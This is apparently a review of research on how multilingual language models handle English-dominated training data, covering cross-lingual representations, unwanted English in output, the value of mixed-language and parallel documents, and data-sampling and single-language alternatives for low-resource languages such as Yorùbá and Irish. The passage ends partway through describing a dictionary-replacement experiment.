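Here b is the vector from a sentence like "The man near the cabinet is", s is the vector from its plural version, and a is the direction, with length 1. If b is (2, 5), s is (7, 1) and a is (1, 0), the new vector is (7, 5), which takes its first coordinate from s and its second from b. If the model now predicts "are" instead of "is", the direction contains information about grammatical number. The researchers also applied a direction found in English to sentences in Italian, Bulgarian and other languages.

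The experiments covered subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and embedded questions such as "I know what she saw", in 15 languages and four models with about 1 billion to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions worked across languages much better than the controls, and they worked better between languages with similar grammar. This is stronger evidence of shared representations than the similarity of two vectors, because changing the vector changed the model's predictions.

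Boguraev and colleagues found hub languages, whose mechanisms worked well in other languages and which responded well to mechanisms from them. They had instead expected the languages with the most training text to supply mechanisms to the others. They could test this expectation only in mGPT, whose training corpus is public. The table shows how a language's hub score correlated with its average grammatical similarity to the other languages and with its number of training documents.

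| Correlation of hub score with | Subject-verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Embedded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

If this holds, a large English share would not by itself make English the source of a model's grammar for every other language. But the evidence is thin. Each correlation uses 7 to 13 languages, and with seven, a correlation of 0.75 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. For pronoun gender, training text mattered almost as much as similarity. Twelve of the 15 languages are Indo-European, and a language that resembles most of that sample will look like a hub. Adding several African languages might produce different hubs.

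### How a second language changes English concepts

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of English, which weakens it. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) dealt with this by training 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same design and tokenizer. Its strictest comparison was between an English-only model trained on about 50 million tokens of English and a bilingual model trained on the same amount of English plus about 50 million tokens of one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian.

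Two separately trained models arrange their vectors differently, so Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one model's vectors to line up 3,000 common English words with the same words in the other model. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. For example, a second language might move "wedding dress" closer to "red" or to "white".

The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. The median excess was 0.16 when both models read the same English documents and 0.18 when they read different ones. The unit has no everyday meaning, but zero would mean that the second language made no more difference than chance. The middle layers shifted most, and the input token embeddings hardly changed. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending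 on the second language.

This experiment is good evidence that one language can change what a model associates with words in another, even when the model sees equal amounts of text in both. However, it measured the effect of other languages on English. In a corpus as unbalanced as MrBERT's, English would presumably shift Irish concepts more than Irish would shift English ones, but the experiment did not test such a mixture. The researchers ran each bilingual condition only once, and they measured internal vectors without checking whether the models' output changed.

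### Unwanted English in the output

In *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual*, Kiulian, Polishko and colleagues (2024) studied the text that Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, writes in Ukrainian and Arabic. They gave it the first three words of 500 sentences in each language and let it continue each sentence for up to 128 tokens. They tested the original model, a version further trained on Wikipedia in English and the target language, and a version that also had tokens from other languages replaced with new Ukrainian or Arabic ones.

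The code-switching measure counts words that contain at least one character from outside the language's alphabet, apart from numbers and punctuation, unless the word fits a rule for acceptable switching. The measure of non-existent words counts words missing from a reference list of 2.6 million words for Ukrainian and 3.9 million for Arabic. Three native speakers per language also marked which texts were free of errors.

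| Language and model | Unwanted foreign words | Non-existent words | Texts without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, original | 51.5% | 8.9% | 26.4% |
| Ukrainian, further training | 0.2% | 3.2% | 38.8% |
| Ukrainian, further training and new tokens | 0.1% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| Arabic, original | 45.0% | 86.3% | 4.0% |
| Arabic, further training | 0.4% | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| Arabic, further training and new tokens | 0.2% | 5.0% | 54.8% |

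Further training almost eliminated the switching, with or without the new tokens. The new tokens mattered more for grammar, especially in Arabic, which had only 70 tokens in the original vocabulary.

These results also help explain why the original Mistral switched into English. The version tested here is a base model, with no fine-tuning to follow instructions, so English-heavy fine-tuning can't be the cause. Kiulian and colleagues attribute the switching to too little pretraining text in the target language, and their remedy supports this explanation. The switching stopped even though the added text was about half English in the Ukrainian case and about 64% English in the Arabic case. As in Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, the amount of text in the other language seems to matter more than the English share. The order of training may also have helped, because the Ukrainian and Arabic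 text came last and models tend to lose some of what they learned earlier.

Further training made the Ukrainian models worse at English. Their scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, fell from 59% to 34%, and to 25% when new tokens were also added, which is the score expected from guessing. Training with smaller adjustments kept the scores at 49% and 51%, but the share of Ukrainian texts without errors was 31% and 42%, lower than before.

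Fine-tuning could still add unwanted English to a chatbot, or remove it. The agents in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* almost never followed instructions to reason in another language, but the experiment can't show whether they learned this in pretraining or later. For the base model, the shortage of text is clearly the better explanation.

### Loanwords and the limits of the measures

The two word counts are not comparable across languages. In Ukrainian, the original model wrote about half of its words in the wrong language, but only 8.9% counted as non-existent. So most of the foreign words must have been on the Ukrainian reference list, which Kiulian and colleagues describe as only mostly Ukrainian. In Arabic, English words probably counted as non-existent too, which would raise the share of non-existent words there.

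The switching measure also relies on a difference in script. It works for English words in Ukrainian or Arabic, but it would work poorly for Yorùbá, which uses the Latin alphabet. It would detect "office", because Yorùbá has no *c*, but miss "bank", whose letters all occur in Yorùbá. A word list would catch some of these cases, but it would also reject real loanwords missing from the list.

Neither measure shows whether a model uses loanwords the way speakers do. A model that always respelled English "keyboard" by Yorùbá rules, and never used *pátákó ìtẹ̀wé*, could score perfectly on both as long as the respelling was on the list. A more direct test would compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in this word. A preference for the loanword would not be enough to show an English bias, because speakers may prefer it too. Testing for bias would also require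 figures on how often people use each word, which are hard to find for a language whose corpus is mostly religious text.

### Reading text that mixes languages

English words may make a sentence in a low-resource language easier for a model to understand. Sheth and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Mohamed and colleagues, report that English words in a text in another language often improve models' performance, whereas words from other languages in an English text lower it.

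A difference in training data would explain the asymmetry. An English word in a Yorùbá sentence has probably appeared in millions of training contexts, so it helps the model interpret the rest of the sentence. A Yorùbá word in an English sentence replaces a common word with one that is rare in the training data. The better score would then reflect the model's ability in English and be weak evidence of its ability in Yorùbá.

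Sheth and colleagues also report that multilingual models do worse on mixed text than on text in a single language. The two findings are compatible if, for example, a Yorùbá-English message is harder for a model than plain English but easier than plain Yorùbá. In that case, a person who writes "blood pressure" in a Yorùbá question might get a better answer than one who uses the Yorùbá term.

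## Does code-switched text in the training data help?

Training on code-switched text can bring a model's representations of two languages closer together, but the gains on practical tests have been small or uneven. Two large experiments on ordinary web text, one with Chinese and one with French, German and Spanish, reached nearly opposite conclusions. Experiments with artificially mixed text also disagree. These studies call almost any mix of two languages in a document "code-switching", including quotations and technical terms that many linguists would not call switches.

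### Stray text in supposedly English corpora

Language models trained on English corpora are surprisingly good at tasks in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that this is partly because the corpora also contain text in other languages. Using a language identifier, they estimated that six English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Such text made up only 0.78% of the training data of RoBERTa, an English model, but the more text RoBERTa had seen in a language, the better it tended to predict that language. The rank correlation between the amount of text and performance had a magnitude of about 0.67, compared with about 0.33 between a language's similarity to English and performance.

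Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, went further and tested models trained without the stray text. They studied PaLM, a 2022 Google model that could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it to. About 1.4% of its training passages contained both English and another language, and from these they extracted more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering 44 languages. They then trained small versions of PaLM, replacing the examples that contained translations, 0.5% of the data, with other text. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the score of a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1. With 8 billion parameters it fell only from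 24.0 to 22.2, so the larger model depended less on such text.

Stray mixed-language text can also mislead researchers who study transfer between languages. Issam and colleagues filtered it out of their corpora and say earlier work largely overlooked this problem.

### Removing mixed documents when English dominates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million tokens of Chinese. About half of the Chinese documents contained some English (51.6% according to the paper's introduction, 51.2% according to its analysis).

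They sorted code-switched text into four types by whether the switch is a whole sentence or something shorter, and whether the second language repeats the content or replaces it. The table shows a made-up English-Swahili example of each type.

| | Annotation: the second language repeats the content | Replacement: the second language takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | She carried maji (water) home. | She carried maji home. |
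| Sentence | She carried water home. Alibeba maji hadi nyumbani. | She carried water home. Kisha mvua ikanyesha. ("Then it rained.") |

A single annotated document can link *maji* to "water" because it includes the translation, whereas a document that replaces "water" with *maji* leaves the model to infer what kind of thing *maji* might be from context such as "carried" and "home".

To measure the effect of all four types together, Wang and colleagues replaced the documents that contained code-switching with others that did not. They compared a model trained on this corpus with one trained on a control corpus designed to cancel out any effect of the new documents themselves. Without code-switching, perplexity on Chinese rose from 40.5 to 66.0 and the MEXA alignment score fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

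Some of the rise in perplexity may have causes other than transfer. If the Chinese test text contained English about as often as the training text did, a model that had never seen English inside Chinese would predict those passages badly, however much it had learned from its English documents. Chinese pages without English probably also cover fewer technical subjects. These explanations fit the fall in alignment less well, because the MEXA score compares whole sentences in one language with their translations.

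### Removing mixed documents when the languages are balanced

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language, which was French, German or Spanish, with 60 billion tokens of each. They searched for mixed documents in two steps. A language identifier scored every sentence, and the researchers averaged the scores, giving long sentences more weight, to estimate the share p of each language in the document. They then calculated the entropy

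H = −Σ p log p

and kept every document above 0.1. A document in one language has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, one that is 98% French and 2% English has an entropy of about 0.1. This step selected 5% of the corpus. A larger language model then checked the selected documents and confirmed about 2% of the corpus as bilingual.

The same model sorted the confirmed documents into three groups:

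- Parallel documents (14%) give the same content in both languages, such as a thesis with two abstracts, a bilingual dictionary or a translated Airbnb listing.
- Code-switched documents (72%) have related content in two languages that do not translate each other. Examples are forum discussions, pages from Pinterest and articles with foreign quotations or terms.
- Miscellaneous documents (14%) combine unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

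For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained one model on the full corpus, one without any bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents put back and one with only the code-switched documents put back. The table shows the BLEU scores.

| Translation | Full corpus | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switched put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
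| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

The paper reports averages of 22.3 for the full corpus, 9.8 without bilingual documents, 20.2 with parallel text and 12.4 with code-switched text. The last three don't match the paper's table, whose columns average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. By either set of figures, parallel documents restored most of the lost quality, although they made up only about 0.3% of the corpus.

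The conclusion that code-switched text contributes very little is true of German but understates its effect in Spanish, where code-switched documents recovered about half of the loss, and in French, where they recovered about a third. The amount of such text can't explain this pattern, because English-German gained the least but had the largest share of code-switched documents, about 2.1% of the corpus compared with 1.1% for English-Spanish. Each recovery figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between languages may be noise.

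The model trained without bilingual documents often failed to write in German, and its translations were worse when it did. Asked to translate 1,000 sentences from English to German, it wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on the full corpus. Most of the other outputs were in English. On the outputs that were in German, it scored 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the full-corpus model. Kiulian and colleagues also saw unwanted English, in Ukrainian and Arabic, but a lack of text seemed to be the cause there. Here the model was trained on 60 billion tokens of German, and it more likely failed to identify the task as translation.

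Other abilities changed much less. When a model had to read a passage in one language and answer in another, its score fell from 30.4 to 27.5. On another question-answering test, the score rose from 21.7 to 23.2. On most tests of understanding and reasoning, the four kinds of model scored within a few points of each other, with no consistent pattern. However, a test can't show a loss if the models already score close to chance. In German, the models scored 22.9% to 25.2% on science questions, where guessing gives 25%, and all scored about 52% on recognising paraphrases, where guessing gives 50%. The stable results on choosing a sensible continuation of a text are better evidence, because the models scored 35% to 39% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

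Shao and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors across the two languages. At the sixth of 24 layers, the share of words whose nearest neighbour in the other language was their translation fell from 40.7% to 19.7% when the training data had no bilingual documents. For sentences, the share fell only from 60.6% to 55.9%. They suggest that text in separate languages is enough to align sentences roughly, which supports understanding. They also suggest that translation requires links between words as well.

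### How the two designs differ

Wang and colleagues concluded that code-switched text is central to multilingual ability, but Shao and colleagues concluded that most of it hardly matters. Their models were about the same size, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English tokens per token of the other language | 100 | 1 |
| Other language | Chinese | French, German or Spanish |
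| Documents that count as mixed | About half of the Chinese ones | About 2% of all documents |
| Translations inside a document | A type of code-switching | Usually a separate category |
| Main measures | Chinese perplexity, sentence alignment | Translation, question answering, reasoning |

The choice of measures explains only part of the disagreement. Perplexity can rise a lot while a reasoning score stays the same, as the experiments on the English share also showed. But both studies measured sentence alignment, and their alignment results also conflict. The MEXA score for Chinese fell by about a third, while the comparable figure for the European languages at the middle layer fell from 93.7% to 92.5%. The two alignment measures differ in detail, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

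Differences in how the studies define code-switching probably matter more. Under Wang and colleagues' categories, a Chinese article that gives the English name of each technical term in brackets is code-switched, even though it also pairs words with their translations. Removing such articles may have deprived the Chinese model of the same kind of word-to-word evidence that the European models lost with their parallel documents. Shao and colleagues' filter may also have missed many mixed documents. A French page with an occasional English word would often pass as French, because one word barely changes a language identifier's score for a whole sentence. Briakou and colleagues sorted 100 English-French passages by hand and classed only 10% as code-switching, because they reserved the term for people alternating languages in a conversation. Shao and colleagues' category covers 73% of their English-French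 documents. This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody has applied a single set of definitions to both experiments.

The imbalance could matter because a model trained on 600 million Chinese tokens gets far less evidence of how Chinese relates to English than one trained on 60 billion French tokens gets for French. This is also untested. An experiment would have to vary the ratio of the two languages and, at each ratio, train with and without the mixed documents. Schäfer and colleagues found that identical copies of English became more aligned when one copy made up most of the data, even without any mixed text, but they did not see this clearly in their English-French models.

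French, German and Spanish share many tokens with English, and these tokens link the languages even if every document is in just one of them. Chinese, which uses a different script, shares far fewer. In the experiments with two copies of English, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* found that completely separate tokens were enough to stop facts from passing between the copies, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. If mixed documents mainly substitute for shared tokens, they should help Chinese more than French. The experiments with artificial mixing test this more directly, because they can apply the same mixing to a European language and to Chinese.

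### Adding artificially mixed text

Wang and colleagues created code-switched text and added it to their English-heavy corpus. With 100 million tokens of it, the model scored 43.1 on a set of benchmarks. A model given 20 times as many additional tokens of ordinary Chinese (2 billion) scored 43.0.

Training on ordinary Chinese text gave clearly better perplexity than training on the mixed text, 29.0 against 38.5. The mixed text may have helped the model apply what it knew from English, but it contained much less Chinese. A team that wants a model to write a low-resource language well would still need more text in that language. Wang and colleagues also reported gains for Romanian and Bengali, which have less text online than Chinese.

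### A controlled test in three languages

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, mixed English, Dutch and Chinese in equal amounts. They followed the rules of BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. They trained eight models of about 98 million parameters for each condition, which lets us see how much the results vary by chance.

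They left a third of each language's documents unchanged. In another third, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek translated some of the words into one of the other two languages, and in the last third it translated about half of the sentences. One English document became "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas", with Dutch words for "village", "the US" and "state". Generating the text cost about $284. The comparison corpus contained the same documents in their original languages.

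Some models received all the text in random order, while others followed a curriculum, with stages that ran from mixed words to mixed sentences to documents in one language. Four more corpora were used to test which feature of the mixed text caused any effect. One was a "word salad", in which foreign words replaced others at random, as in "Transduction is a wisselkoersen term", where the Dutch word means "exchange rates".

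The table shows sentence retrieval accuracy among 997 candidates, averaged over the later layers. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The last column is the average score on the competition's tests.

| Training text | English-Dutch retrieval | English-Chinese retrieval | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language per document, random order | 78.5% | 5.4% | 46.44 |
| Mixed, random order | 88.8% | 65.5% | 46.55 |
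| One language per document, in stages | 79.0% | 5.5% | 46.36 |
| Mixed, in stages | 87.5% | 61.4% | 46.72 |
| Mixed words only | 85.5% | 48.1% | 46.59 |
| Mixed sentences only | 86.1% | 46.6% | 46.70 |
| Documents followed by their translations | 86.0% | 25.3% | 46.56 |
| Word salad | 76.2% | 4.2% | 46.08 |

Mixed text raised English-Chinese retrieval by more than 50 points and English-Dutch retrieval by about 10, as English and Dutch were already well aligned without it. This difference is the best support for the explanation based on script, but Dutch is also closely related to English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of script from that of relatedness. The experiment also shows that mixed text can help without a large imbalance between languages, because all three had about the same amount of text.

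The word salad did not improve alignment, so mixing languages helps alignment only if the inserted words make sense in context. Coherent mixing also produced better retrieval than whole documents followed by their translations, although such parallel documents had been far better than code-switched ones in Shao and colleagues' translation tests. The two results need not conflict, because retrieval depends on matching sentences having similar vectors, while translation also requires the model to produce the right words in the right language, and parallel documents contain direct examples of this. Rooryck and colleagues add that their kinds of mixed text differ from Shao and colleagues' code-switched category.

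The 5.5% figure understates how well the unmixed models did. For a typical English or Chinese sentence, they ranked the right translation about 105th out of 997, whereas guessing would put it around 499th. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that mixed text refines a rough alignment that already exists.

Mixed training also helped with words that were not involved in the mixing. The researchers matched 1,102 pairs of words. In each pair, one word had appeared as a foreign insertion, and the other had neither appeared as an insertion nor been replaced by one. They measured how highly the model ranked each word's correct translation among similar candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixed training improved the median rank by 0.064 for the inserted words and 0.045 for the others. This matters for languages with small dictionaries, because mixing can help even with words it does not cover. The gain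 in alignment also lasted through the final stage of the curriculum, when the models saw only documents in one language.

The improvement on the competition's tests was much smaller. The model trained on mixed text in stages scored 0.36 points higher than the one trained on unmixed text in the same stages, the only statistically significant difference among the four main conditions. The unmixed model trained in stages scored lowest of the four, but its 0.28-point gap to the unmixed model trained in random order could be due to chance. These tests may not show much, because models this small do little better than guessing on many of them. On choosing a sensible continuation of a text, for example, nearly all the models scored between 26% and 27%, and guessing would score 25%.

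### Results that point the other way

Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) followed the same competition rules in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* and found almost the reverse pattern. They trained English-Dutch and English-Chinese models, replacing about 10% of the words with dictionary translations. Retrieval from English to Dutch rose from 13.9% to as much as 30.5%, while retrieval from English to Chinese fell from 5.6% to between 2.6% and 2.8%. The models' average score on Chinese tests that needed no further training, including tests of grammar, also fell by about 4 points.

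Their models also show the weakness of raw cosine similarity that MEXA avoids. English and Chinese words with the same meaning moved closer together, but so did unrelated English and Chinese words, so the model became no better at distinguishing translations from unrelated pairs.

Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor Chinese results. English and Chinese sentences may have few places where a word from the other language fits. Their dictionary was also noisy, because the competition's rules made them build it from a limited amount of translated subtitles. The second reason fits the word salad result, since inserting wrong translations turns part of a sentence into word salad. The study by Rooryck and colleagues also supports it, because coherent mixing of the same two languages worked well there. But the two teams used different retrieval methods and different numbers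 of languages, and neither tested the other's mixed text in its own system.

Imitating human patterns of switching made little difference. Huang and colleagues tried switching only nouns, verbs and adjectives, in line with Myers-Scotton's account of which words speakers insert. They also tried starting with a lot of switching and reducing it to none, as bilingual children tend to do. For English and Dutch, random switching at a constant rate gave the best retrieval. They also point out that in Wang and colleagues' experiment, inserting Chinese words into English text kept helping as the amount grew, but inserting English words into Chinese text helped only up to a point.

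Better alignment might still not carry knowledge from one language to another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* tested this by adding invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared a set number of times in each language. The study then compared how much a model's accuracy in one language rose with each appearance in the other language and with each appearance in the same one:

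score = 100 × (gain per appearance in the other language / gain per appearance in the same language)

An English-Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% on a scale where 100% means that reading a fact in English helps the model answer an Arabic question about it as much as reading it in Arabic. Randomly replacing words with their translations raised the score only to 2.2%, even after the researchers had tried different amounts of mixing. This is strong evidence against the idea that scattering foreign words through text lets a model use in Arabic what it learned in English. It is weaker evidence about coherent code-switching, because the replacement ignored context.

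The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) lists other positive results. In one, a curriculum that moved from mixed words to mixed sentences to text in one language transferred ability to Korean, Japanese and Indonesian. That work continued training an existing model, whose original corpus may well have contained mixed text, so it is weaker evidence on whether code-switching matters in pretraining.

### How far the tested languages are from low-resource ones

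Most of these experiments used languages with abundant text, in some cases artificially limited. Wang and colleagues used 600 million tokens of Chinese, which is nearly as many as MrBERT had for Irish but about 57 times the Twi text available for AfriqueLLM. Rooryck and colleagues used only about 33 million words per language, which is closer to the size of a low-resource corpus, but they had just as little English. None of the main experiments combined very little text in one language with a great deal of English.

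Briakou and colleagues came closest to testing low-resource languages. Their low-resource group had 29 of their 44 languages, including Amharic, Khmer and Lao. With five example translations in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 6.6 for translation from these languages into English, and 5.0 when it was trained without the training examples that contained translations. The difference is in the expected direction, but both scores are too low for useful translation. They also found that the amount of bilingual text in a language closely followed the amount of ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.94, so a language with little text on the web is likely to have little bilingual text too.

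Yorùbá and Swahili share an alphabet with English, as French does, which suggests that mixed documents would add little alignment. But they are unrelated to English and have little text of their own, which makes them more like Chinese in Wang and colleagues' corpus. The experiments didn't test this combination of features, so they don't show which would matter more.

Artificial mixing would also be harder in such languages. The DeepSeek model that wrote Rooryck and colleagues' text had plenty of English, Dutch and Chinese to learn from, but 44% to 53% of its attempts to mix whole sentences into Chinese passages failed an automatic check. Most of the failures were passages it had left unchanged or translated completely. A model that writes poor Yorùbá would add its own errors to the corpus, and few people would be available to check the result.

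Text in which speakers mixed the languages themselves would avoid this problem, but hardly any of it is in a form that a language model can train on. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of recorded conversations in 16 African languages and varieties, notes that speakers switch between English or French, regional languages and local ones, often several times in one utterance. It contains 61 hours of transcribed speech across all 16, which is roughly half a million words at an ordinary speaking rate. The smallest of the pretraining experiments used 100 million words.

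## What helps a low-resource language when English dominates the data?

A developer can repeat a language's scarce text during training, train a separate model on that text, or put some of the language's words into English documents. These options are inexpensive, but in most tests they have raised scores by only a few points. Continuing to train an existing model and adding more text in the language have produced larger gains. Developers can combine any of these with better tokenizers and cleaner corpora.

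### Reading scarce text more often

By default, a training program draws text from each language in proportion to the amount available. Doddapaneni, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *A Primer on Pretrained Multilingual Language Models*, found that most developers of multilingual models flatten these proportions. The usual method is temperature sampling:

probability of a language = s^(1/τ) / Σ s^(1/τ)

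Here s is the language's share of the available text, the sum runs over all the languages, and τ is the temperature. With τ = 1 the shares stay as they are, and a very high τ makes them nearly equal.

MrBERT's corpus has 4.12 trillion English tokens and 638 million Irish ones, a ratio of 6,456 to 1. If a team sampled from these two languages with a temperature of τ = 3.3, the ratio in its training data would be 6,456^(1/3.3), or about 14 to 1.

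| τ | English tokens per Irish token | Irish tokens in the run | Readings of the Irish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,456 | 15 million | 0.02 |
| 1.43 | 462 | 216 million | 0.3 |
| 3.3 | 14 | 6.5 billion | 10 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 50 billion | 78 |

Training on the same text too many times makes a model memorise it. In the scaling-law experiments with scarce German, models could read the text 15 to 20 times without this problem, so ten readings of the Irish text are probably safe. Longer runs would repeat the text many more times. If Tamayo and colleagues had applied τ = 3.3 to all 35 languages of MrBERT's corpus, English would have dropped from 70% of the text to about 12%, and Irish would have risen from 0.01% to 0.9%. Over MrBERT's 5.9 trillion training tokens, the model would have read its Irish text about 80 times and its Occitan text about 185 times.

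UniMax, a rule that Chung and colleagues proposed in 2023, caps how many times a model reads each language's text and divides the remaining tokens equally among the other languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares it with temperature sampling. Gamayun is a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 12 languages, which its developers built mainly for Russian. They first trained test models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows the perplexity of these test models.

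| Sampling method | English | Bulgarian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.37 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature, τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, at most six readings | 8.68 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

At τ = 3.33, perplexity fell by 17% in Telugu and rose by 14% in English. At τ = 1.43, Telugu improved by about half as much, and English perplexity rose by only about 1%. UniMax was the worst for English and did not help Telugu. The team kept proportional sampling because it cared most about English and Russian, but a team that cared about Telugu could reasonably choose τ = 1.43.

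English test scores can fall even if English keeps its share of the data. In one set of runs by Foroutan and colleagues, English made up 40% of the tokens in each run and 25 other languages made up the rest. The models averaged 50.1% on English tests under proportional sampling and 43.2% under temperature sampling at τ = 3.3, although the English loss was almost the same. The scores probably fell because temperature sampling reduced the amount of German and French in the training data.

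Resampling also repeats whatever errors the scarce text contains. Text quality seemed to matter when Gamayun's developers mixed English with different amounts of Russian or Chinese from the mC4 web collection. More Russian steadily improved the model's Russian. Beyond a certain point, more Chinese hardly improved its Chinese and did more damage to its English, which the team attributes partly to the quality of the Chinese text. Foroutan and colleagues advise developers to spend more effort on enlarging and cleaning low-resource text than on balancing languages.

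The same formula can serve very different aims. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, uses τ = 1.21 to lower English's share only from 94.3% to 89.7%, matching its share in Llama 2's training data. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026), which covers 104 languages, uses an exponent of 0.3, equivalent to τ = 3.33. It measures each language's text in bytes, which gives extra weight to scripts that need several bytes per letter.

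Gamayun's developers also changed the mixture during training, raising the share of English from about 37% to about 70%. On English tests, the resulting model matched one trained on more than 70% English throughout, and it did better in the other languages. Foroutan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of languages did not affect the final loss outside English. Gamayun's advantage may simply have come from the larger amount of text in other languages in its first stage, so the experiment doesn't show that the order itself helped.

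### A separate model for each language

A model trained on a single language doesn't share its parameters with English, but it also learns nothing from English. Early experiments suggested that single-language training gave worse results for the smallest languages. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested multilingual BERT on finding names in 99 languages. For the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias, it did much worse than an older system without BERT. They then trained single-language BERT models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yorùbá (whose Wikipedia was only 10 megabytes), and these did even worse than multilingual BERT. Training on pairs of related languages narrowed the gap to multilingual BERT but did not close it. Wu and Dredze concluded that the languages had too little text for this kind of pretraining, with or without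 other languages.

Comparisons of single-language and multilingual models have given mixed results. Doddapaneni and colleagues describe a Basque model trained on 216 million tokens that beat multilingual BERT, which had 35 million tokens of Basque, by 1.5 to 10 points on four tasks. In a Portuguese comparison, multilingual BERT did better on average than a single-language model trained on more text. Doddapaneni and colleagues could not say how much text a language needs before a separate model is the better choice.

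Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, trained 1,154 small models of up to 125 million parameters, each on one of 350 languages. Training made ten passes over each model's text, which ranged from 5 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. They adjusted these sizes for script, since Khmer, for example, needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content.

They compared these models with large multilingual ones and with bigram models, which use counts to predict each token from only the one before it. If *maji* follows a certain token 30 times out of 100, the bigram model gives it a probability of 0.3 after that token. To keep differences between tokenizers from affecting the comparison, they measured the probability that each model gave to the second half of a sentence, given the first half.

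The bigram models did better than XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, in 24 of 102 languages, and better than BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion, in 20 of 46. The Goldfish models did better than XGLM in 60 of the 102 languages and better than BLOOM in 32 of the 46. They also did better than MaLA-500, a version of Llama 2 extended to 534 languages, in 111 of 175. But they did better than a larger version of XGLM, which covers only fairly well-resourced languages, in just 2 of 30.

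A multilingual model's list of languages can be misleading. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training text included only 0.07 megabytes, or roughly 12,000 words, of Akan, the language that includes Twi.

XGLM and BLOOM date from 2022, but an updated version of the Goldfish paper also tests small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. In a test in 74 languages, models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, so chance was 50%. The Goldfish models averaged 78.8%, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters 78.0%, and Llama 3.2 77.4%. On two tests of common sense, also with a chance level of 50%, Gemma 3 scored 59.7% and 58.5%, while the Goldfish models scored 55.1% and 52.3%. The Goldfish models had learned grammar about as well as models eight times their size, but they knew less about the world. The comparison doesn't cover the much larger commercial models.

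Chang and colleagues also show how much text a separate model needs. The English model trained on 5 megabytes, about 1 million tokens, completed the prompt "Goldfish are" with "a few years of the most of the most". Grammatical sentences began to appear at 100 megabytes, or about 20 million tokens. Only 166 of the 350 languages had that much text.

Training a model on about a dozen languages is a compromise between training on one and training on a hundred. Gamayun, one such model, averaged 48.4% on a set of Bulgarian tests, compared with 32.1% for Llama 3.2, although Llama 3.2 had trained on over three times as many tokens. But Gamayun's developers also trained it specifically to answer multiple-choice questions, and Bulgarian has far more text than Yorùbá. For languages with little text, the closest comparison comes from experiments that mixed them with a large amount of English.

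### English documents with some words replaced

Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, tested whether a bilingual dictionary can help a model use what it learns from English. They worked in four steps:

1. They gathered text in the low-resource language from *FineWeb2*. This came to 96 million tokens for Yorùbá, 146 million for Igbo, 435 million for Amharic and 672 million for Swahili.
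2. They built a dictionary from Wiktionary, with 4,197 entries for Swahili and about 675 for Yorùbá.
3. They chose 90% of the English text at random and replaced up to 70% of its words with dictionary translations. The dictionary often lacked enough words to reach 70%.
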